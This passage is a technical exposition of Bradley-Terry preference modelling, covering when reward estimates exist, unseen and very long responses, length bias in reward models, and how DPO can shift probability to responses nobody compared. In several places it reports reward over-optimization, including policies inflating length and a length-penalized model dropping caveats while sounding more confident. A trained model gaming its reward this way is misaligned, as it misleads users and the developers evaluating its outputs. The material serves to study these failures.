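The ranking A, B, C alone fails the condition because it puts C below everything else. Suppose a second rater gives the ranking C, A, B. Now A is above B in both rankings, B is above C in the first, and C is above A in the second, which completes the cycle. Maximizing the likelihood gives A a reward 1.27 above B's and C a reward 0.25 above B's. Two rankings can therefore be enough for three responses, even though B never ranks above A.

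Hunter's example is the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 36 races with 43 drivers in each and 87 drivers in all. Four drivers came last in every race they entered, so the condition failed. After those four were removed, it held for the remaining 83.

A finite estimate can still be poor. One of the 83 drivers, P. Jones, entered a single race and finished fourth. His estimate was 4.15, with a standard error of 1.57. M. Martin had the best average finish of the drivers who entered all 36 races, but his estimate was only 2.08. Jones's single race is weak evidence that he was the better driver.

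### How many comparisons make an estimate likely

A developer can check Ford's condition only after collecting the comparison results. To plan the comparisons, the developer needs to know how likely the condition is to hold.

With two responses, no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists if the same response wins every comparison. If their rewards differ by 1, this happens with probability 0.21 after five comparisons and 0.04 after ten. If their rewards differ by 3, the probability is still 0.62 after ten. With three equally good responses and one comparison for each pair, a finite estimate exists only if the results form a cycle, which happens in two of the eight equally likely outcomes, or a quarter of the time.

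For any finite number of comparisons, there is a positive probability that no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Hunter points out that an estimate that is infinite with positive probability has no ordinary standard deviation, so the usual standard errors should not be read as estimates of one.

Bong and Rinaldo give the most general existence guarantee among the results here that allow very large gaps in quality. They weight each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the true probability that one of the two responses wins. An even match has a weight of 0.25, but a comparison with a reward gap of 3 has a weight of only 0.045, because its result is nearly certain in advance. They then build a matrix in which each off-diagonal cell holds minus the total weight of the comparisons between that pair, and each diagonal cell holds the total weight of all comparisons involving that response.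 The second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ, is zero if the graph is disconnected, and small if only a few low-weight comparisons connect two groups of responses.

If λ is at least 2 log n, then by their theorem the probability that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√n. For example, if 27 equally good responses are compared once per pair, λ is 27/4, or 6.75, just above the required 6.59, and the theorem limits the probability of failure to about 0.38. The actual probability is below one in a million. The bound is therefore very loose for short lists, but it is useful because it applies to any comparison graph, including irregular ones.

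Bong and Rinaldo show that their result includes earlier ones, which assumed more regular designs, as special cases. Simons and Yao (1999) assumed that every pair is compared equally often. A 2020 paper by Ruijian Han and others instead assumed a random design, in which every pair has the same probability p of being compared. Both papers also limit the odds that the best response beats the worst, which equal exp(highest reward − lowest reward). If these odds grow too quickly as the list gets longer, the worst responses may never win.

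The newest result, from *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026), drops the requirement that all pairs be equally likely to be compared. Each pair can have its own probability, as long as none is below a floor, p_min, so some responses may take part in far more comparisons than others. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate exists and is unique with probability tending to one, and the largest error in any reward difference shrinks to zero. The trade-off is that the range of the true rewards must stay bounded as the list of responses grows.

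| Result | Which pairs meet | Odds of best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| Simons and Yao (1999) | every pair, equally often | grow more slowly than √(n / log n) |
| Ruijian Han and others (2020) | each pair with probability p, where p shrinks more slowly than (log n)/n | grow more slowly than np / log n |
| Bong and Rinaldo | any graph in one piece with λ ≥ 2 log n | no separate limit, but large gaps reduce λ |
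| Han, Luo and Xu (2026) | each pair with probability at least p_min, where n × p_min grows faster than (log n)² | bounded |

All four results assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that the outcomes are independent once the pairs are chosen. Bong and Rinaldo note that Simons and Yao's argument also works under a weaker limit on the odds, n / log n.

The expression (log n)/n recurs because a random graph with an edge probability below it tends to be disconnected. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) treats it as a basic requirement for the same reason, and extends the existence result to models that include measured features as well as a score for each contestant. The number of pairs that must be compared increases with the number of features.

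With 1,000 responses to one prompt, (log n)/n is about 0.0069, so about 3,450 of the 499,500 possible pairs would be compared, and each response would appear in about seven comparisons on average. Even then, we should expect about one response to be left out of every comparison. A developer who chose the pairs deliberately could link all 1,000 responses in a single ring with 1,000 comparisons, but the estimate would be finite only if each response beat the next one around the ring.

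## Why unseen and very long responses break the condition

A ring of 1,000 comparisons can link 1,000 responses once the developer has chosen which 1,000 to rank, but a language model's responses don't come from a fixed list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^L strings of length L, which is 2.5 billion for two tokens and about 10^47 for ten. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the set is infinite without a length limit. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but if each has its own reward, Ford's condition holds only if every string has won at least one comparison and lost at least one.

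### The comparison graph of a preference dataset

Raters normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so the graph of a whole dataset has at least one separate piece for each prompt. This is harmless because each prompt's rewards have an arbitrary zero point. The condition has to hold only within each prompt.

A typical dataset doesn't meet the condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the usual N/2 comparisons for N responses with a theoretical minimum of order N log N for estimating N scores from random comparisons. For 20,000 responses, that is 10,000 comparisons against roughly 200,000. The contrast is a little unfair because nobody needs to link responses to different prompts. With two responses per prompt, each pair needs only two comparisons with opposite results, or 20,000 in all, but that is still twice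 the usual 10,000.

Adding raters makes the fitted gap between two responses finite only if the raters disagree. In MultiPref, four raters judged each pair. If each rater picks the better response with probability 0.84, roughly the figure implied by the agreement rate of InstructGPT's contractors, all four agree on about half of the pairs, and the fitted gap for those pairs is still infinite.

Extra responses don't necessarily help satisfy Ford's condition either. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains policies on whole graphs of preferences. Its base model produced eight responses to each of 400 coding problems from the APPS benchmark, and an automatic verifier sorted them into levels. On 53% of the problems, all eight landed on the same level, so no response beat another. On 29% there were two levels, and on 18% three or more. Arrows in the graphs run only from higher levels to lower ones, so none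 of the 400 graphs contains a cycle and none satisfies the condition. Human raters could still create cycles by disagreeing.

Suppose three of the eight responses pass and five fail. Of the 28 pairs, 15 contain one response that passed and one that failed, and the fitted probability that the passing response wins is 1. In the other 13, both responses passed or both failed, and no chain of wins links them, so the probability is arbitrary. The rewards of all strings outside the eight are also arbitrary. Because fitted probabilities of 1 require infinite reward differences, no finite rewards maximize the likelihood, and even approaching its upper limit leaves most of the rewards undetermined.

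### One response that nobody samples

Even unlimited data can be insufficient to fix these problems, as Hong and colleagues prove in Proposition B.5. If some response y* has zero probability of entering a comparison, then any minimum of the DPO loss, averaged over the whole distribution from which comparisons come, is not unique.

For a separate reward model the proof takes one line, because changing r(x, y*) changes no term in the loss. DPO's implicit reward is less free. It comes from a policy whose probabilities must add up to one, so nobody can raise the implicit reward of y* and leave everything else alone. Hong and colleagues therefore lower all the others together. Take a policy π̂ that minimizes the loss, pick any number s between 0 and 1, and define

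π̃(y | x) = s π̂(y | x) for every response except y*,

π̃(y* | x) = 1 − s [1 − π̂(y* | x)].

The first line takes the same fraction of probability from every response except y*, and the second adds the removed probability to y*, so the total is still one. The implicit reward of every response except y* changes by the same amount, β log s, so the difference between any two of them doesn't change. Since y* is in no comparison, the loss depends only on these differences, so π̃ also minimizes it.

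In the bread example, suppose that 73% of an unlimited number of raters prefer A to B, and that nobody ever compares C with anything. With β = 1, the earlier policy, with probabilities of 0.232 for A, 0.256 for B and 0.512 for C, fits these preferences perfectly. Setting s to 1/2 changes the probabilities to 0.116 for A, 0.128 for B and 0.756 for C. A's implicit reward falls from 0.84 to 0.15 and B's from −0.16 to −0.85, so the difference is still 1. Setting s to 0.01 raises C's probability to 0.995, while setting it to 2 gives 0.464 for A, 0.512 for B and 0.024 for C. Any probability for C strictly between 0 and 1 fits the raters' choices equally well.

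The proposition applies only when the loss has a minimum. If A wins every comparison with B, the loss has no finite minimum, so the proposition does not apply. The same is true when every other response is compared only with one shared response that always wins, although Hong and colleagues list this design among the causes of multiple minima.

### Unlimited data and finite data

A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any pair of responses can occur if the developer samples both independently from the reference policy without restrictions. But restrictions are common. A maximum length excludes every longer response, and top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens at each step, excludes many shorter ones. The excluded responses have exactly zero probability of entering a comparison, so Proposition B.5 applies to them.

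If the training comparisons exclude nothing, the Bradley-Terry model is true and the true rewards are finite, then unlimited data determine the rewards. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) split the expected loss into a constant and a weighted average of the divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, taken over the pairs that the data distribution compares. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities agree, so any minimum of the loss reproduces the true reward gap for every pair that can occur.

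Their guarantee covers only those pairs, but chains extend it. If a finite chain of possible comparisons links any two responses, adding the gaps along the chain gives the difference between them, even when the set of responses is infinite. Without such a chain, the gap between two groups of responses stays arbitrary, as it does with finite data. Hong and colleagues write that nobody knows a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness with infinitely many candidates. In this special case, with a true model and unlimited data, the argument supplies one: the graph of possible comparisons must be in one piece. (For DPO, the normalizer Z(x) must also be finite, or no policy corresponds to the rewards.)

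A comparison graph can be disconnected even when every response appears in it. Suppose a developer worries that raters favour long answers, and so compares short responses only with short ones and long responses only with long ones. No amount of this data can determine whether the long responses are better than the short ones.

A finite dataset is a different matter. With n comparisons, at most 2n responses have met another response, and infinitely many have not. So the estimate from unlimited data can be unique although the estimate from every finite dataset is not. For a closed list of contestants, this contrast disappears as data accumulate. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound for n items whose graph is connected, with at least m comparisons for each pair that meets. The probability that both sides of every such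 pair win at least once is at least

1 − n(n − 1) [κ / (1 + κ)]^m,

where κ is the odds of the best item against the worst. If both sides win, each link has arrows in both directions, so the connected graph is also strongly connected. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, κ is 7.39, and 38 comparisons per pair are enough for a probability of 95%.

Under the bound, the number of comparisons needed per pair grows only with the logarithm of n. Even for all 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, about 17,000 comparisons per pair would be enough if the rewards still spanned a range of 2. However, the developer would need to compare almost 10^470 different pairs just to connect the graph.

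Han and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a one-unit resistor. In their error bound for large lists, one term grows with the resistance between the two responses. Two responses compared directly 100 times, with no other route between them, have a resistance of 0.01, while a chain of 100 single comparisons has a resistance of 100. No comparisons connect an unseen response to the others, so the resistance between them is infinite.

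### Very long responses

A length limit makes the set of possible responses finite, but the set is still far too large for comparisons to cover. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible responses, and a billion comparisons could include at most two billion of them. A trained policy will almost never produce most of those strings, so this count exaggerates the problem. A more useful measure is how often the policy repeats a response that raters have already compared.

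Suppose a policy never assigns any token a probability above 0.9. Any response of 100 tokens then has a probability of at most 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If the data contain eight such responses to a prompt, the chance that the policy's next response matches one of them is below 1 in 4,000. Any response of 1,000 tokens has a probability below 10^(−45). Real policies often assign a token a probability above 0.9, so repeats are more common than this, especially for short factual answers. A developer could plausibly collect wins and losses for both "yes" and "no", but when the prompt asks for an essay, nearly every new response is missing from the data.

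Removing the limit adds another problem, because no distribution can give infinitely many strings the same probability. The total would be either zero or infinite, when it must be 1. Whatever the sampling method, at most 1,000 strings can have a probability of 0.001 or more. The combined probability of all responses longer than L tokens must also shrink to zero as L grows. For example, if a policy stops with probability 1% at each step, about 0.004% of its responses exceed 1,000 tokens, and about one in 7 × 10^21 exceeds 5,000. Raters could therefore compare samples from this policy for centuries without seeing a response that long.

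### Coverage

These rare responses would matter little if the trained policy never produced them. Coverage is the extent to which the data includes the responses that the trained policy may produce. One way to measure it is to divide the policy's probability for each response by the data distribution's probability for it, and take the largest ratio. The largest ratio is 1 if the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the policy can produce a response that has no chance of entering the data.

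With unlimited length, the ratio can be unbounded even though every response has a chance of entering the data. Let the data come from the reference policy, which stops with probability 1% at each step, and let the trained policy be identical except that it stops with probability 0.5%. Its average response is about twice as long, 199 tokens instead of 99. For a given response of L tokens, the ratio is

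0.5 × (0.995 / 0.99)^L.

This ratio is 77 at 1,000 tokens and about 43 billion at 5,000, yet the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.31. The penalty in the RLHF objective limits only this average, which can stay small while the ratio grows without bound as responses get longer.

This policy is the exact optimum for a reward that depends only on length, adding about 0.005β per token. With β = 0.1, a thousand extra tokens add only 0.5 to the reward, a bias that a developer could easily overlook. If the per-token bonus were twice as large, the sum Z(x) would be infinite and no optimal policy would exist. If all rewards lie within a fixed range, the ratio cannot exceed exp(range/β), but this limit may be too large to help, since a range of 2 with β = 0.1 allows a ratio of almost 500 million.

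This measure is calculated for each response separately, so it doesn't detect that the developer never pairs long responses with short ones. Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure called connectivity that covers both problems. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, the difference between their reward gaps on the training pairs is divided by the difference between their rewards on the responses of interest, ignoring a constant for each prompt. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all choices of the two functions. The paper's bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

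If each response's reward can vary independently, two reward functions can agree on every response except one unseen one. Their reward gaps on the training pairs are then identical, so if the unseen response is among those of interest, connectivity is zero and the error bound is infinite. The same happens if the two functions differ only on long responses, by a constant, and no training pair compares a long response with a short one.

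### When rewards are not free

A neural reward model scores every response with the same weights, so its rewards for different responses are linked. Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity for a simple model of this kind, a linear layer on top of fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested it on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback.

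| Training data | Connectivity (× 10^−4) | Reward margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

All four values are above zero, whereas with free rewards the unseen test responses would have made them zero. The model also ranks most of the test pairs correctly. Its lower accuracy with HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF fits Pukdee and colleagues' explanation that these datasets emphasize safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. But four datasets are weak evidence for the measure, and PKU-SafeRLHF has roughly the same accuracy as HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. Another reward model produced the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model, not with people.

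Proposition B.5 therefore shows only that the comparisons alone do not determine a trained network's reward for an unseen response. That reward need not be arbitrary, but any restriction on it has to come from the network or from the way developers train it. Theoretical work often assumes such a restriction. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), for instance, assumes that pairwise comparisons identify the parameters of the optimal policy. If each response had its own free parameter, a single unseen response would violate this assumption.

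The proposition isn't specific to DPO either. When rewards can vary freely, a separate reward model has the same freedom as DPO's implicit reward and one fewer constraint. A DPO policy also shares its weights across responses, just as a reward model does. The lay summary for the 2025 conference version of *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, however, describes the Bradley-Terry model as adequate for training reward models in general and places the flaw in DPO's implicit reward.

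Hong and colleagues' stronger evidence against DPO comes from an experiment. After DPO training, they compared the implicit rewards of ordinary losing responses with those of responses written for other prompts, which almost any rater would reject. The mismatched responses did not score substantially lower, so in that experiment, at least, shared weights did not make up for the missing comparisons.

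## How a neural reward model scores responses it has never seen

A neural reward model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates the reward from them using the same weights for every response. It can therefore score any response, even one that no rater has compared with another. The score's reliability depends on how the weights were trained.

### Rewards calculated from features

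In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of p features,

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_p φ_p(x, y).

In a standard reward model, φ is the last hidden state of the language model, typically a few thousand numbers, and w is the linear layer on top. For each comparison, let d be the winner's features minus the loser's. The log-likelihood is the sum of log σ(w · d) over all comparisons, so fitting w is logistic regression on feature differences. Sun and colleagues trace this version of the Bradley-Terry model to a 1973 paper by Springall. Sports analysts use the same idea to rate a team from its line-up or budget before its first match.

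Two conditions now replace Ford's. The estimate can be unique only if the difference vectors d span the whole feature space. If they don't, some nonzero vector v is at right angles to all of them, and w + v fits the data exactly as well as w. (A feature that depends only on the prompt always has a difference of zero. Its weight is arbitrary, but this is harmless because it adds the same constant to every response.)

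As with free rewards, a finite maximum exists only if the data are not separated. The data are separated if some w scores at least one winner above its loser and no winner below its loser, so there is no finite maximum if some w ranks every observed pair correctly. If each response has its own feature, w is again a list of free rewards, and the two conditions together are equivalent to Ford's condition.

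Shared weights can link responses that no chain of comparisons connects. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an example with four options whose features are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Raters compare the first option only with the second, and the third only with the fourth. The comparison graph is in two pieces, but the feature differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) span the plane, so the comparisons determine both weights. If the second option beats the first in three comparisons out of four, and the fourth beats the third in three out of five, then w_1 + w_2 = log 3 and w_1 − w_2 = log 1.5, which gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.35. The model then predicts that the second option beats the fourth 59% of the time, although nobody compared them. It would also score a fifth option that appeared in no comparison.

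These predictions depend on the reward being a weighted sum of the two features. The comparisons can't confirm that it is, because two weights can match any two observed win rates.

### Accuracy and length

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy out of 10 and length in hundreds of tokens. Raters compare ten pairs of 300-token responses. In each pair, one response is a point more accurate than the other, and the more accurate response wins in eight of the ten pairs. The fitted weight on accuracy is log(8/2), or 1.39. The difference in length is zero in every pair, so any weight on length fits the comparisons equally well. With a weight of 0.1, a 5,000-token response scores 4.7 higher than an equally accurate 300-token response, but with a weight of −0.1 it scores 4.7 lower.

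Varying both features doesn't help if they always vary together. Suppose the more accurate response in each pair is also 100 tokens longer, and again wins eight times out of ten. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.39. A model that rewards only accuracy and one that rewards only length can both fit perfectly, but they rank a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one in opposite orders. Ten more pairs with equal accuracy and a length difference of 100 tokens would determine each weight separately. If the longer response won six of them, the weights would be 0.41 for length and 0.98 for accuracy.

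### What gradient descent selects

Training returns one set of weights even when the data allow many. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a positive multiple of

Σ (1 − σ(w · d)) d,

which is a combination of the difference vectors. If no pair varies in length, the weight of length therefore stays at its starting value, which may be zero or a small random number.

When accuracy and length always vary together, both weights grow at the same rate from zero and end at 0.69 each, so length gets half the credit. This split depends on the units. If the developer measures length in tens of tokens, every length difference is 10 instead of 1, and length gets 99% of the credit for the same ten choices. In a network, the equivalent of the units is how strongly the hidden state responds to each property, which pretraining largely determines.

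The case with no finite maximum is common in large models. If there are at least as many features as pairs and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some w solves w · d = 1 for every pair, whichever responses the raters picked. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that under gradient descent the weights then grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest w that gives every winner a score at least 1 higher than its loser's.

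A single pair can change this direction a lot. If every winner is one point more accurate and 100 tokens longer, the maximum-margin direction weights the two features equally. If we add one pair in which the winner is one point more accurate but 50 tokens shorter, the shortest w that satisfies both constraints is (1, 0), which ignores length.

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. With one pair, one feature and a step size of 1, the winner's lead after t steps is about log t, which is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee et al., 2018) shows that with a fixed step size, the margin approaches its maximum only at the rate 1/log t. These results are for linear models, with extensions to some simple networks. A reward model that also trains its hidden layers changes the features φ during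 training, so the maximum-margin direction is at best a rough guide to what it learns.

### What early stopping changes

Developers stop training long before the weights reach any limit, which helps the model predict on new data. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyse data that follow a logistic model with noise and have more features than examples. They show that if gradient descent stops at the right time, the expected loss on new data approaches its lowest possible value and the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks to zero as the data grow, whereas running to convergence makes the expected loss infinite and leaves a constant error in the probabilities. The right stopping time in their theorem depends on the unknown true weights, so developers have to choose it with held-out comparisons.

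Early stopping acts much like a penalty on large weights. Wu and colleagues prove that, with matching settings, the two methods give weight vectors whose norms differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees. Early stopping keeps the weights finite, but if the two responses in every training pair are equally long, the weight on response length still comes from the initialization.

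The stopping time also affects predictions for new pairs, as an example in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows. Suppose the fitted probability that C beats B is 0.02, and that A beats C with a fitted probability of either 0.9999 or 0.9801. The loss on the comparison between A and C is close to zero in both cases. But the predicted probability that A beats B, which no rater has compared, is 0.995 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first, which doesn't match its own formula.)

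Such differences matter little when a developer samples several responses and keeps the best, because the reward model then only has to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues make this argument about reward models in general, but the RLHF objective also depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore lead to different policies.

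### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculate how training on one comparison changes the reward of a response outside the data. If A beats B and only the linear layer learns, one step changes C's reward by

η [1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))] × [φ(C) · φ(A) − φ(C) · φ(B)],

where η is the step size. C's reward rises if its hidden state is more like A's than like B's. In the bread example, C asks how long the dough rose, which is close to A's advice, so its reward probably rises. That seems a sensible guess. However, a response that repeated A's advice and added a false claim would probably gain as well.

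A neural reward model can rank unseen responses very accurately when the preference is simple. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The winner was always one of four handwritten expressions of agreement, and the loser was one of four expressions of disagreement. The trained models ranked paraphrases with different words correctly every time. Implicit reward models trained on the same pairs ranked only about 2% of the paraphrases correctly.

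Ordinary preferences are harder to predict. Razin and colleagues also trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on the general chat dataset UltraFeedback and once on the mathematics dataset RewardMATH. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training data | New pairs from the same dataset | Similar content in a different form | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
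| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | 97.1% | 98.8% | 50.5% |

For UltraFeedback, the different forms were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the other domains were mathematics and code. For RewardMATH, the different form was another mathematics benchmark, and the other domains were chat and code. In the RewardMATH case, the reward model was almost perfect on mathematics but no better than chance on chat and code. Larger models and broader data would presumably improve this, but the result shows that accuracy on familiar pairs can be a poor predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

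Sun and colleagues prove a weak guarantee for new pairs from the same source as the training comparisons. They bound the error of a neural network that calculates rewards from a d-dimensional summary of the text. If the true preference probabilities have smoothness β′ and a second regularity constant α, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−(1 + α)β′ / [(1 + α)β′ + d]), where n is the number of comparisons. With β′ = 2, α = 1 and a modest d of 100, halving the bound takes 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many comparisons. Real reward models clearly learn faster than this, so the text they score must have much more structure than the theorem assumes.

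Scores for unseen responses become less reliable when a policy is trained to maximize them. By 2023, researchers had described over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while response quality falls. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder version in which the prompts also came from a different dataset than the reward model's training pairs. Responses were optimized by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 405 samples, and a larger reward model measured their quality. The existing method GRM improved quality under reinforcement learning, but quality fell as the number of samples grew. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, did the reverse. The most robust reward model had a second output trained on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. However, the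 larger reward model used to measure quality was also trained on preferences, so it could share some of the same errors.

### Length beyond the training range

Length is the easiest feature to push beyond the range of the training data, because a policy can always write more. Suppose the training responses have between 100 and 500 tokens, and the model has learned a small bonus of 0.1 for every 100 tokens. The bonus is hard to notice within this range, where a 500-token response beats an equally good 100-token response only 60% of the time. If the same bonus applies to a 5,000-token response, that response scores 4.5 higher than an equally good 500-token response and beats it 98.9% of the time.

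This bonus has an even larger effect on the policy. If the reference policy stops with probability 1% at each step, as in the earlier example, and β = 0.1 and rewards are otherwise equal, the bonus raises the optimal policy's average response length from 99 tokens to almost 20,000.

A network's length bonus might keep rising linearly beyond 500 tokens, level off at 600, or become a penalty, and comparisons between responses of 100 to 500 tokens fit all three possibilities equally well. In practice, optimization does make responses longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training raised the average response of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescales the rewards to discourage length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of the extra length was therefore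 unnecessary for that gain, at least by the benchmark's measure of quality.

### Penalties and normalization

The obvious correction is to subtract a fixed amount per token from the reward. Another is to collect pairs in which length and quality are uncorrelated, which *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) credits to Singhal and others. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines the two. It balances the lengths in the training sample and includes a length term in the training loss, writing the reward as a quality score plus ρ times the length. The quality score is then less likely to reflect the raters' preference for long answers. But if longer responses were always better in the data, fitting the model could not separate the two terms, and the developer would have to choose ρ.

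*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists dividing the reward by the response's length. This is flawed for Bradley-Terry rewards because their zero point is arbitrary but can change which response ranks higher after the division. A developer therefore needs to justify a zero point before dividing by length. For example, suppose a 200-token response has reward 2 and a 100-token response has reward 1.5. Per 100 tokens, they score 1 and 1.5, so the shorter one ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from both rewards changes no preference probability, but the scores become −4 and −8.5, so the longer one ranks higher.

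Similar corrections exist for policies trained without a reward model. R-DPO, which Ryan Park and others proposed in 2024, subtracts α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. A longer winner starts with a lead, so the policy has less need to favour it. SimPO, from the same year, replaces the implicit reward with (β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x), the average log-probability per token times β, and asks the winner to lead by a set margin. Here the division does no harm to the zero point, because log-probabilities have a fixed one.

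These methods all address a bias in the learned reward, but none of them creates an estimate where the comparisons give none. If A beats B in the only comparison, R-DPO adds a constant to the gap, and its loss still falls as the gap grows. SimPO's loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, and neither loss includes C, which was not compared.

Correcting for length bias can also create a new bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs for each setting. At the highest penalty, the average response had 170 tokens instead of 204. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the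 change. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy penalized for length can gain reward by dropping its caveats.

A correction applied after the reward model is trained can fail less visibly. Lamparth and colleagues tested one that estimates the effect of length on the reward and subtracts it. On one benchmark, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those the new bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that took. The overall correlation was small only because it pooled responses to different prompts, whereas training uses differences between responses to the same prompt.

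### When preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

If no set of rewards reproduces the raters' preferences, the decomposition of the loss by Pukdee and colleagues still applies, but the fit can only minimize the weighted divergence, not bring it to zero, even with perfect features and unlimited data. The divergence weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the fitted rewards depend on the choice of pairs as well as on the raters.

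This dependence can be strong when preferences form a cycle. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and every predicted probability is 50%. If A and C are compared a tenth as often as each other pair, A's reward is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, although only 20% of raters prefer A to C. If A and C are never compared, the prediction rises to 94%.

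Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that makes the Bradley-Terry model exactly true. If the winner comes from one distribution, p_+, and the loser independently from another, p_−, the preferences follow the model with reward

r(x, y) = log [p_+(y | x) / p_−(y | x)].

Developers can build training pairs by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The reward then measures how typical a response is of the strong model rather than the weak one. Suppose the two models write identical text, except that the strong one stops with probability 0.5% at each token and the weak one with probability 1%. The reward then rises without limit by about 0.5 for every 100 tokens, so a 5,000-token response scores 22.7 higher than a 500-token one. More data would not remove this bonus, because length does predict the winner in these pairs and the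 reward model is correct to use it.

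## How direct preference optimization can move probability to unseen responses

DPO trains the policy directly, and the policy's probabilities must add up to one. If the winner and the loser together become less likely, the unseen responses together become more likely, whether or not they are good.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a winner w, a loser l and an unseen response u. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the only comparison is w's win over l, and β is 0.1. These three policies fit the comparison equally well.

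| Policy | w | l | u | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.394 | 0.489 | 0.49 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.489 | 1.55 |
| R | 0.943 | 0.0094 | 0.047 | 0.489 | 0.71 |

The policy affects the DPO loss only through the ratio of w's probability to l's. That ratio was 1 under the reference and is 100 under all three policies. The gap between the implicit rewards is therefore 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, and the loss is −log σ(0.46), or 0.489. Q has the same loss as the other two policies even though it gives w, the response the rater preferred, a fortieth of its reference probability.

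The implicit reward of u is 0.03 higher than that of w under P, 0.53 higher under Q and 0.23 lower under R. The data contain no evidence about this difference. Because β is small, the change of 0.76 from R to Q raises u's probability from 5% to 99%.

### Optima that almost never produce the winners

In this example, w won the only comparison, so the DPO loss has no finite minimum. Hong and colleagues' proof that an unseen response makes the minimum non-unique therefore does not cover it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter.

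Their Proposition 1 says that at every global minimizer, the ratio of each winner's probability to its loser's, divided by the same ratio under the reference, is infinite. Corollary 1 adds the assumption that every reference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is then a global minimizer exactly when it gives all its probability to responses that never lost, and gives every winner some probability, however small. (A softmax with finite parameters never outputs an exact zero, so training can only approach such a policy.)

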